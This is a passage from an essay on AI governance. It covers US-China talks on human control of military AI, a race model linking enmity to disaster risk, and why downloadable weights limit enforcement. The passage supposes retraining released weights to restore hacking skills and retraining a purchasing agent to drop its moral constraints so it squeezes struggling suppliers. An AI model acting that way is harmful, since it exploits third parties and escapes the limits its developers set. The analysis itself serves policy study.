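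The United States and China have also discussed limits on AI. As Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Donald Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping in November that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said both countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

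Rules about human control would protect one use of latitude, which is waiting for a person's approval. An agent that waits loses time to a rival that doesn't, unless the rival has to wait too. The same rules wouldn't help an agent that spares a competitor or gives up part of its profits.

The talks could also make the race safer by reducing enmity, even without a binding rule. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, if two teams know each other's skill, lowering their enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%. Real governments are harder to describe with one number, and a few friendly statements may not change how either country would feel about losing.

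### Why downloadable weights limit enforcement

A government can stop a company from releasing a model, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so anyone with enough computing power can try to train the missing hacking skills back into the model. An approval rule in one country won't keep out models released elsewhere, and evaluators inside a company can't see what strangers do with its weights. An international agreement would have the same gap unless every country with a capable developer joined and prevented dangerous releases.

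Latitude is especially easy to lose this way, because users have a commercial reason to remove it. Del Pinal and colleagues shaped a small model's principles with only 1,000 training examples, and a seller might be able to undo such training with about as many. If retraining the most restrained purchasing agent cost $10,000, and removing its moral options earned each client another $2,000 a year, five clients would earn enough extra to cover the retraining within a year. The seller could keep the constraint against lying, since it protects the clients from lawsuits.

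Open weights do less to weaken rules about conduct. A company that runs a retrained model must still obey fraud laws where it does business, and customers can still sue it. Running millions of agents also takes large data centres, which governments can find and inspect. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so rules for the leading developers would cover the most capable systems for at least that long.

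Small operators are much harder to control. A seller with a few rented servers and a retrained purchasing agent can obey every law and still press struggling suppliers for a final 2% discount.
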